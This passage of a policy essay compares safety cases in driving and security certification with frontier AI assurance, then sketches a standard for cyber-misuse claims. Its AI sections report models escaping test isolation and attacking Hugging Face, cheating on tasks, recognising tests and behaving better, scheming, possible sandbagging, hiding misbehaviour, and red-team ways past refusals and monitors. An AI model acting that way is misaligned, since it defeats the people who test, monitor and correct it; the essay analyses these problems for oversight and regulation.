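The authority must establish through spot checks that the argument is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer has implemented it. It also checks whether the test plans are robust enough to demonstrate safety, and it can inspect confidential analyses at the company's premises. If it is not satisfied, it refuses approval. The manufacturer also needs a separate certificate for the processes and staff training that make up its safety management system. This certificate lasts at most three years. The authority must withdraw it if it finds major failings that the company does not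 fix immediately, and the vehicle may then lose its approval too.

Assessors must be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 21448. ISO had replaced the latter with a full standard two months before the Commission adopted the regulation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended other parts of the regulation in March 2026 but left this reference unchanged, so EU law still refers to a provisional document that ISO has withdrawn. The outdated reference probably does little harm, because an assessor can learn the newer text.

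The Commission has also limited how many vehicles may rely on such approvals. Under its small-series scheme, a manufacturer can register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type in the EU each year. The March amendment lifted this limit only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. In exchange, these systems must pass additional tests, and the authority sets the pass/fail criteria.

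### The UN regulation and the UK Act

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for two parallel texts on automated driving, one for each of the international agreements on vehicle standards. In March, Japan's representative had explained that both texts rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes an approach based on a safety case rather than a single performance figure.

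Draft UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in December, although many announcements called it adopted in June. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, members have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. Individual countries can still decline to apply it.

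The authority that grants an approval judges the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competence also cover countries that receive an approval, and the United Kingdom's representative answered that they do not. A country that applies the regulation may therefore have to accept a vehicle because experts elsewhere found its safety argument convincing. To make these judgements more consistent, the UN working group has drafted guidance on interpretation and evidence for manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

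The other text is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that the United States has joined. It also requires a valid safety case, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Each member is expected to start incorporating some or all of the regulation into national law, but can decline if it explains why. China has said its national rules will build on the text with more detailed provisions.

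Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving. A vehicle qualifies only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The Act requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Ministers can set detailed requirements for authorisation in regulations, though the Act does not use the term "safety case". If the transport secretary is not satisfied, the vehicle is not authorised. The transport secretary can also suspend or withdraw an existing authorisation. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information can be committing a crime. Cruise's incomplete reports after its 2023 crash suggest why such a rule is useful. The government has aimed to implement the full scheme in the second half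 of 2027.

### The United States: a bill but no duty yet

No federal rule in the United States yet requires a safety case. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposal for a voluntary programme for automated vehicles. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), industry comments suggested few companies would join, while safety advocates wanted something stronger. NHTSA is also preparing new guidance, which would not be binding, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a chapter on safety cases among those the agency was considering in October. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

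The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the US Congress in February, would go further by barring manufacturers from selling an automated vehicle without a safety case to support their conclusion that it poses no unreasonable risk. NHTSA would have to issue a matching safety standard by 30 September 2027. Each manufacturer would certify its own safety case and show it to NHTSA on request. The bill was still pending at the end of June and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

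A safety case would also protect the manufacturer from some state laws. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that states could not ban the sale of a vehicle if its manufacturer had developed a safety case that met the bill's requirements. In testimony on an earlier draft, Brooks (2026) objected that companies could deploy vehicles commercially without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

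| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who judges the argument | If it is unconvincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | National approval authority | No approval |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not in force before late January 2027 | Authority of the country that grants approval | No approval there |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Enacted, full scheme still to come | Transport secretary | No authorisation |
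| US SELF DRIVE Act | Bill, pending at the end of June | Manufacturer, with regulator's access on request | No approval to refuse; the regulator would have to take enforcement action |

### Security certificates across borders

Governments have more experience accepting each other's judgements in security. Since 2014, members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement have had to accept each other's certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the product conforms to a Protection Profile that members developed together. Before that, the limit was EAL4 for all products. If a German body certifies the encrypted drive at EAL5 without such a profile, Japan has to recognise only the parts of the evaluation up to EAL2.

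The ceiling is higher where a shared profile specifies what to test and leaves less to evaluators' own judgement. The UN driving regulation has no comparable ceiling, although approval authorities have far less experience with safety cases for driverless cars than security laboratories have with smart cards.

Some European governments went further under an agreement called SOG-IS, recognising each other's certificates up to EAL4 in general and up to EAL7 for smart cards and a few other kinds of hardware. The EU then gave Common Criteria evaluation a basis in EU law when the Commission adopted a certification scheme called EUCC in January 2024, under the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The scheme has applied since 27 February 2025. It replaces national schemes for the same products, and every member state must recognise its certificates.

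EUCC has two levels of assurance, "substantial" and "high", based on how strong an attack the evaluators tested for. Products that meet the usual requirements for EAL1 to EAL3 fall under substantial, and those from EAL4 upward under high. Only a national authority, or a body it has authorised, can issue a high-level certificate.

An EUCC certificate lasts at most five years, unless the national authority approves a longer period. The holder must watch for new vulnerabilities and analyse their effect, and the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. These duties probably matter more than the expiry date, because new attack software could make a certificate obsolete almost five years before it expires, as in the encrypted drive example.

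Certification under EUCC is voluntary unless another law requires it, but a certificate can also have legal effects under other laws. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, a product with a European cybersecurity certificate can be presumed to meet the security requirements the certificate covers. Article 42 of the AI Act allows the same presumption for the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, once the Commission has cited the certification scheme in the Official Journal.

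### Why a Technical Specification gives no presumption

Many EU product laws state general requirements and leave the details to standards. The Commission asks a European standards body such as CEN to write a standard, checks the result, and cites it in the Official Journal if it is suitable. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. A company can use another method, but it has to show that the method satisfies the law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that such a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it.

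A Technical Specification cannot give this presumption. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, defines a harmonised standard as a European standard adopted at the Commission's request. Any other technical specification from a European standards body, including a CEN Technical Specification, is a "European standardisation deliverable". The Commission may request either, but Article 10(6) provides for the citation of harmonised standards only.

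The term "technical specification" is confusing because the same regulation also uses it for any document that sets technical requirements, including every European standard. Not every technical specification is a European standard, though, and the Commission cannot give a document published as a TS the status of a harmonised standard by citing it.

ISO documents do not by themselves give a presumption of conformity. For ISO 21448 to give one, CEN would have to adopt it as a European standard at the Commission's request, and the Commission would have to cite it. ISO/PAS 8800 could not take this route while it remained a PAS. A committee that publishes a provisional specification therefore gains time but gives up the strongest legal effect an EU standard can have. This may be reasonable while experts disagree, because an authority that later finds the specification weak does not have to overcome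 a presumption in its favour.

### General-purpose models under the AI Act

Article 40 of the AI Act extends the presumption of conformity to general-purpose AI models. The Act imposes additional duties on providers of models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. Under Article 55, these providers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial tests that try to make the models misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure from attackers.

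The duty to use standardised protocols took effect in August 2025, before European standards bodies had produced any harmonised standard for these models. Until one appears, the Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice under Article 56 to demonstrate compliance. A group of independent experts drafted the code, the Commission published it in July 2025, and the Commission and member states assessed it as adequate the following month. Most large Western developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

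A provider that follows neither the code nor a harmonised standard has to demonstrate another adequate way of complying, which the Commission assesses. The Commission can also evaluate models itself, demand changes, restrict a model's availability in the EU, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

Under Article 41, the Commission may write common specifications itself if the standards process fails, for example because the standards bodies refuse its request or miss the deadline, and if it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable period. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A provider can depart from them if it justifies its own solution as at least equivalent. The Commission could use Article 41 to give legal force to the content of a good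 Technical Specification, but it would have to request a standard first.

| Document | Effect for a provider of a model with systemic risk | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity | None known for general-purpose models |
| Common specifications | Presumption of conformity | None known for general-purpose models |
| Code of practice | A way to demonstrate compliance, without a presumption | In use since August 2025 |
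| Technical Specification | No presumption; the provider can cite it as evidence | No effect unless turned into another document |

The Commission first asked CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, for standards in 2023, before the Act's rules on general-purpose models were final. Their joint committee has worked mainly on standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. By December 2026, no harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to have been cited in the Official Journal. The code, which its drafters meant as a stopgap, was still the main reference for providers and the Commission.

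### Can an outsider check an argument?

Regulators prefer requirements that an outsider can check without relying on anyone's opinion. US law requires federal motor vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". In 1972, an appeals court sent back a rule on airbags and similar restraints because the regulator had not specified the test dummy precisely enough for laboratories to get repeatable results. An argument-based standard is much less objective than that rule, because it lets the manufacturer choose most of the claims and much of the evidence.

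However, objective tests can leave out what matters. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed adapting its brake standard to vehicles without pedals. These vehicles would still have to stop within a fixed distance, which any laboratory can measure. The standard would not cover whether a vehicle brakes at the right moment, so a car that never brakes for pedestrians could pass the test. NHTSA treats the timing of braking as a separate question about the driving system.

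Defenders of safety cases can reply that an outsider can check an argument's form and coverage, and whether a qualified independent person reviewed it. The SELF DRIVE Act takes a similar approach but requires no independent review. It would let the regulator set "objective content requirements", so an official could confirm that a safety case contains a hazard analysis and an acceptance criterion without deciding whether either is adequate.

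Checking the form would catch a claim that had no evidence, but not a mistake like the shuttle's. Checking coverage is more useful, especially if the regulator asks for specific facts. An official who had to look for the dates and road conditions of every test would have seen that all 600 trials took place in June. Requiring a count of the different stop signs in a test set would work the same way. Both checks give a reviewer good reason to doubt the argument without requiring an opinion about it.

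Regulators can also check whether a reviewer was independent, saw the evidence and received answers to objections. A reviewer's signature doesn't establish this. The Nimrod's adviser was nominally independent and endorsed the safety case without examining it properly. A regulator could also test reviewers by giving the same safety cases to two of them separately. If each accepted 80 out of 100 cases at random, they would agree on 68 on average. Agreement on 90 would therefore be good evidence that they applied similar criteria, while agreement on 70 would be little more than expected by chance.

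Even then, two reviewers could agree because neither had thought about leaves, so the reply succeeds only in part. An outsider can reject a careless safety case by checking whether the developer did the required work and disclosed the facts that others need to challenge it. Those checks cannot establish that a well-presented safety case is true.

The legal consequences should reflect this limit. Suppose an EU authority wrongly accepts an argument for 1,500 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year. The fleet would cause about 0.45 deaths a year at the indicative criterion, or four or five if the true risk were ten times higher. At that higher risk, 150,000 vehicles would cause about 450 deaths a year. Limiting the number of vehicles, issuing certificates that expire and requiring monitoring all reduce the damage from a bad judgement while evidence accumulates.

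The SELF DRIVE Act would give a self-certified argument much more weight by overriding state bans. American manufacturers already certify their own compliance with vehicle safety standards, which the Act's supporters can cite as a precedent. Self-certification works for seat belts partly because the regulator can buy a car and repeat the test. The regulator has no equivalent way to check a safety case, although it can investigate crashes afterwards, as it did in May 2026 when it opened an inquiry into the robotaxi developer Avride.

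The presumption of conformity raises the same problem for AI models. If the Commission cited a standard that only required a well-formed argument, a provider could be presumed to have mitigated systemic risks adequately even though nobody had tested that claim. Article 40 allows a narrower presumption, because the presumption extends only as far as a standard covers the legal duties, and the Commission can cite parts of a standard. It could cite the parts on evaluation records and incident reports, which an outsider can check, and still judge for itself whether the mitigation is adequate.

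## Which of these methods carry over to frontier AI

Records of evaluations and incidents should carry legal weight only if the evaluations suit frontier models. The argument for borrowing methods from driving and security depends on six premises, each of which was at least roughly true in those fields.

| Premise | In the earlier fields |
|---|---|
| The ignorance is of the same kind | Car makers could count injuries but lacked the mileage; security evaluators rated attackers' effort because they could not measure security |
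| Developers can bound how people use the system | BMW's system works only in motorway traffic jams |
| Failures are frequent and visible enough to learn from | Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week and must report its crashes |
| The system stays the same long enough for an assessment | An encrypted drive keeps its firmware until the maker updates it |
| The system behaves under test as it does in use | A stop sign detector processes a test image like any other |
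| Competent assessors independent of the developer exist | Private laboratories evaluate security products, and national bodies review their work |

### What developers have already borrowed

Researchers began adapting safety cases to frontier models before anyone had tested these premises. Clymer and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments by what is supposed to keep people safe, such as a model's inability to cause a catastrophe or controls that would stop one. Buhl and colleagues argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, then wrote templates for particular arguments, including the argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks.

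Barrett and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter method, to an argument of this kind about cyber misuse. They found it hard to quantify their confidence, but the attempt improved the argument. Habli and colleagues (2025) proposed the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, in which claims about a model are only one part of a safety case for the whole system and its setting.

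Companies have adopted the idea of safety cases too. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies in 2025, quotes a commitment to write an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals, or goals their developers did not intend. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI still treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation.

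The safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice asks for similar reasoning. Signatories assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define tiers of risk, compare the model with them, leave a safety margin, and explain to the Commission why the remaining risk is acceptable. Each provider sets its own tiers, much as a company defines acceptable risk under UL 4600. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices match the code and a California law. The framework covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases.

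Some safety engineers think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that most frontier safety cases cover only the moment of release and rely on tests in which the developer found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and bird-strike tests supply only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also found a template that placed evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two.

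The criticism is fair, but following established practice would not be enough either, since the Nimrod's safety case came from an industry that had used the method for years. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a more basic worry, similar to Leveson's. He thinks safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk from the start of development. That would answer Greenblatt if developers did it, but a company that starts writing its safety case shortly before a launch has a strong reason to look for reassurance.

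### Measures that keep running out

The best-known measure of what frontier models can do is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. It is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. It is doubling about every 3.6 months.

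METR keeps running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described its expanded task set as nearly saturated by February. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Harder tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

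The results also depend on statistical choices. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. With an error that large, the true value of the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A standard could therefore rely on the trend more safely than on a threshold such as 40 hours.

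Task length is an uneven scale for measuring AI capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The link between tests and real work is weaker still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use their companies' models. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those in the companies' data. Tasks that need judgement may explain part of the gap. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon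 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These figures describe what a model can do, not how much harm it causes. Car makers at least had an agreed unit of harm, injuries per mile. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for researchers, found no single concise definition of safety for AI and autonomous systems. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. But Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only if someone expects it to cause harm on that scale.

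Earlier standards can help with frontier AI even though it is poorly understood. The Common Criteria had no unit of harm, as frontier AI has none now, but evaluators still compared products by estimating the effort an attack would take. That approach suits misuse, because evaluators can estimate the attacker's effort. It helps much less when a model causes harm without an attacker. The driving standards also offer little in that case, because they count outcomes that a frontier developer may never be able to observe safely.

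### Limits that a model may cross

Nobody can define an operational design domain that covers everything a general-purpose model does, but developers can still control some conditions of use. Buhl and colleagues point out that deployment ranges from access through a company's own service to publication of the model's weights. On its own service, a company can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it permanently loses these controls once it publishes the weights.

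A frontier AI model may also get around the limits set for it, which BMW's traffic-jam system has never tried to do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which its models got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to attack it.

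The isolation failure shows that engineers can misjudge a boundary around a capable model, even on their own premises. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for these tests, which limits what we can learn from the incident about a released product, but the isolation was supposed to work without those safeguards.

A better response is to limit what the safety case claims without restricting how the model is used. A safety case about network attacks needs no evidence about medical advice, so a developer could complete it without listing every way customers use the model. However, a set of narrow claims doesn't cover harms that fall between them. A developer could also choose convenient boundaries, as the maker of the certified network camera did by assuming that no attacker could reach the camera's local network.

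### Rare disasters and hidden misuse

Minor failures of frontier models are common and often easy to find. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning detected many cases of cheating on tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks of trying.

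Catastrophes are too rare for developers to use as data. By the rule of three, three years without one would give 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one a year, which is too high to serve as an acceptance criterion.

OpenAI's policy paper recommends agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them with experience. This is sensible for frequent failures and resembles UL 4600's use of leading indicators. But AI engineers have no equivalent of the traffic data used to estimate injuries from false braking. Nobody knows how many attempts to evade a monitor precede a serious incident, so fewer attempts would be encouraging but would not show how much the risk of a serious incident had fallen.

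Misuse is also hard to detect. A criminal who used a model to break into a network has no reason to report it, and the victim may know only that someone got in. Some evidence exists, but it is split between the developer's conversation logs and the victim's network logs. A standard could require developers to search their records when an investigator supplies details of an attack. These searches would lay the groundwork for misuse statistics, much as decades of police reporting did for metro-wide crash statistics. They would not reveal attacks made with published weights, because no developer has logs of those.

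METR also warns that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Recorded incidents might then fall only because the models had become better at hiding them, a problem crash investigators do not have with cars.

### Assessments that outlast the model

Cotra notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A Common Criteria evaluation takes months or years, so a conventional certificate could arrive after a newer model had replaced the one evaluated.

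Faster reviews have also had trouble keeping up. METR published its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November. It had already published a summary of its evaluation of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September.

Fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. Ullrich and colleagues point out that the data a system processes while running also influence what it does. A language model given a new search tool or longer instructions may do things that the evaluated version did not, even without retraining.

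Waymo faces a milder form of this problem and pools the mileage of all its releases. Frontier AI developers could similarly use evidence from one model to support safety claims about the next. The EU code allows a limited version of this. A provider does not need an outside evaluation of a risk if it can show that the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed for that risk. The comparison is reasonable for a small update, but the old evidence is weakest for a model whose abilities have grown a great deal.

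Assessors can also examine things that change more slowly than the weights, such as the monitoring system, the incident procedure and the rules for stopping a training run. As with UL 4600's safety cases, a developer can reuse an argument about these for a new model if it has recorded which claims depend on the old one. The developer would still need new evidence about each model's abilities.

### Models that recognise tests

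METR's 2026 progress report states that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they can and do choose to behave better. If this is right, the premise that systems behave the same in tests as in use is false for current frontier models, at least in tests of how they tend to behave.

Bloomfield and Rushby ask how well evidence separates a true claim from a false one. By that measure, passing a test is much weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe model can often recognise the test. With the pass rates assumed for the shuttle's November trials (95% if safe, 10% if unsafe), a pass multiplied the odds of safety by 9.5. Suppose an unsafe model recognises the test in 80% of trials and passes those as often as a safe one would. Its overall pass rate rises to 78%, and a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. More trials of the same kind would not help much if the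 model recognised all of them for the same reason.

Models' awareness of being tested affects how to interpret results that safety cases already use. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, as an example of risk reduction. The two organisations trained models to reason about safety rules before acting, and the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend) fell from over 10% to under 1%. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work showing that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. Some of the fall may therefore have occurred because the models became better at recognising tests.

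A version of this problem arose in car emissions testing. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. The EU later added emissions tests on ordinary roads. These tests worked because testers could measure the exhaust without relying on the car's software, and the software has few ways to detect a test on a public road.

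METR is considering a similar remedy, highly realistic simulations, but is unsure whether they are feasible. It is also exploring probes that read a model's internal activity, checks of its written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and investigation of real incidents. An assessor could eventually use these to learn how often the model recognised a test, which would allow a correction like the one above. For now, a developer should probably treat good behaviour in a recognisable test as weak evidence and bad behaviour as strong evidence.

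Tests of ability are somewhat less exposed to this problem, because a model that completes a hard task has shown that it can do it. A failure is harder to interpret, since a capable model may have underperformed on purpose. METR judged deliberate underperformance unlikely for GPT-5, based partly on the model's reasoning and partly on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about how the company had trained and tested the model. An outsider with only the test scores could not have reached that judgement.

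### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly worked with a finished model for a short time. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

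| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and staff | Six people | Six people for four months | On site for six weeks |
| Subject | Risk assessments | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
| Developer's power over publication | May require redactions | May request redactions of confidential information | May redact confidential information and request delays |

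Some of the details come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

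Critics think this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She argues that staff help assessors find their blind spots. In the shuttle case, the reviewer who knew about the wet leaves had worked at the hospital for years.

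Redaction can leave readers with a conclusion but little evidence to check it against. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of what it could not discuss. Buyers learn less than this about the tests in a Common Criteria evaluation, but there a national body does review the laboratory's findings.

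Evaluators can be more or less independent of the companies they assess. Anthropic says they should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will assess OpenAI's training mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly declined.

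Competent assessors exist, but there are few of them, and METR does a large share of the work. It evaluates models from both Anthropic and OpenAI and produces the measure many people use to compare them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months and is hiring, which should help with capacity, but a second opinion would have to come from another organisation with comparable access.

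OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. In September it had published its own principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A committee could soon write better principles, because the questions are familiar from other industries. Even without an agreed measure of AI risk, it could specify who may speak to assessors, what a company may redact, and how assessors protect the secrets they see.

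### A provisional standard for one claim

The methods may fit better if a committee starts with a single claim, such as that a released model does not let an unskilled person carry out a serious network attack. OpenAI has already had to address this risk. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's Astra model had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The developer of such a model cannot argue that the model lacks the ability, so the safety case has to rest on safeguards.

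**The claim and its context.** The sketch covers one version of a model, with named tools and safeguards, on the developer's own service. "Unskilled" means without training in computer security. A "serious" attack stops an essential service for a day or causes more than $1 million in damage. Both definitions are arbitrary, but they are easier to dispute than the word "catastrophic". The claim excludes models with published weights, because their users can remove the safeguards.

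**The topics.** The developer chooses its argument but has to address a list of topics, graded as in UL 4600.

| Topic | Status |
|---|---|
| What an unskilled person can do with the model when its safeguards are off | Mandatory |
| How often disguised requests, or requests split between accounts, get past the refusals | Mandatory |
| How fast monitoring detects an attack, and what the developer then does | Mandatory |
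| Whether the same disguise defeats both the refusals and the monitoring | Mandatory |
| How fine-tuning by customers weakens the safeguards | Required, unless the service offers no fine-tuning |
| Whether the model recognised the tests | Highly recommended |
| Treating refusals of direct requests as evidence about disguised ones | Pitfall |

The question of whether the model recognised the tests is only highly recommended, because nobody yet has a dependable way to answer it. A developer that omits it must record why. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal by Clymer and colleagues to turn safety arguments into hard standards, arguing that a safety case should change with its system. The list avoids most of that problem because it fixes the questions but leaves the answers open. Feakins and colleagues also see a use for industry standards on particular hazards, similar to the integrity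 levels in ISO 26262.

To apply the effort rating, evaluators would try to get past the safeguards and score each successful attack with the Common Criteria's points for attack potential. Suppose an expert with public knowledge and an ordinary computer needs three weeks to find wording that defeats the refusals. Finding it scores 10 points. If the expert then posts the wording online, anyone can copy it in a minute, which scores 0. The sketch therefore uses the smart card evaluators' practice of scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its use.

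It requires at least 10 points for use by an unskilled person. Because an unskilled person gets no points for expertise, this normally means more than two months of work, including the attack itself. Unlike the maker of an encrypted drive, the developer can repair its service on the same day. If it blocks published wording within three days, and an unskilled person needs ten days of help to complete an attack, that wording alone is not enough to complete it. The argument then depends on evidence that the developer responds within three days.

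For a human trial, the developer recruits 100 people without security training and asks them to use the model to attack an isolated copy of a real company's network, with permission. A second group tries the same attack with other freely available tools, so that the developer can measure how much the model helps. If nobody in the first group succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, if one in 100,000 of a service's 100 million users tried an attack, up to 30 could succeed. To lower that limit to one, the developer would need about 3,000 participants and no successes. A trial of realistic size can therefore expose a bad safeguard, but it can't prove that a safeguard is good enough for a service this large.

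Some defeaters would disprove the claim, such as one unskilled participant completing a serious attack in a week. Others would remove its support, such as an assessor discovering that better software around the model doubles its performance, that the monitoring did not cover one type of account, or that the model's reasoning mentioned a test in most trials. The developer has to answer each finding in writing. If it redacts the evidence, the assessor has to be free to say so.

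**Events that force reassessment.** The developer must reassess the claim when it changes the weights or adds a tool, when a published method of evading the safeguards works for more than three days, or when an investigator links a serious attack to the service. The developer may not cite the claim until it has done so. Under a comparable rule in the EU code, providers update their reports when something materially undermines their reasoning, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

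Such events can happen faster than a committee can react. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was revising its framework because Astra was close to the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had met it. The vote on a Publicly Available Specification alone takes eight weeks, so the list of events has to be in the document from the start.

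**The stability date.** A specification published in early 2027 could have a stability date at the end of that year. If METR's measure kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold in twelve months. Over the six-year life of a Publicly Available Specification, it would double 20 times and grow about a millionfold. This extrapolation is a reason to give the document less than six years, though it isn't meant as a forecast.

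Methods that lack agreement go into a companion Technical Report, which cannot impose requirements. It would describe ways to detect test recognition, to predict success on real networks from success on a copy, and to estimate how many people will try. It would also give the reasons for and against the 10-point threshold, because the threshold has no empirical basis yet.

Each part of the sketch has a precedent, and each fits imperfectly.

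| Part | Main precedent | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and context | UL 4600 and the Common Criteria's target of evaluation | Users, or the model, may actively work around the limits |
| Topics | UL 4600's graded prompts | UL's panel could draw on a century of road accidents |
| Effort rating | Attack potential in the Common Criteria | The points assume that people supply the expertise, and here another model could |
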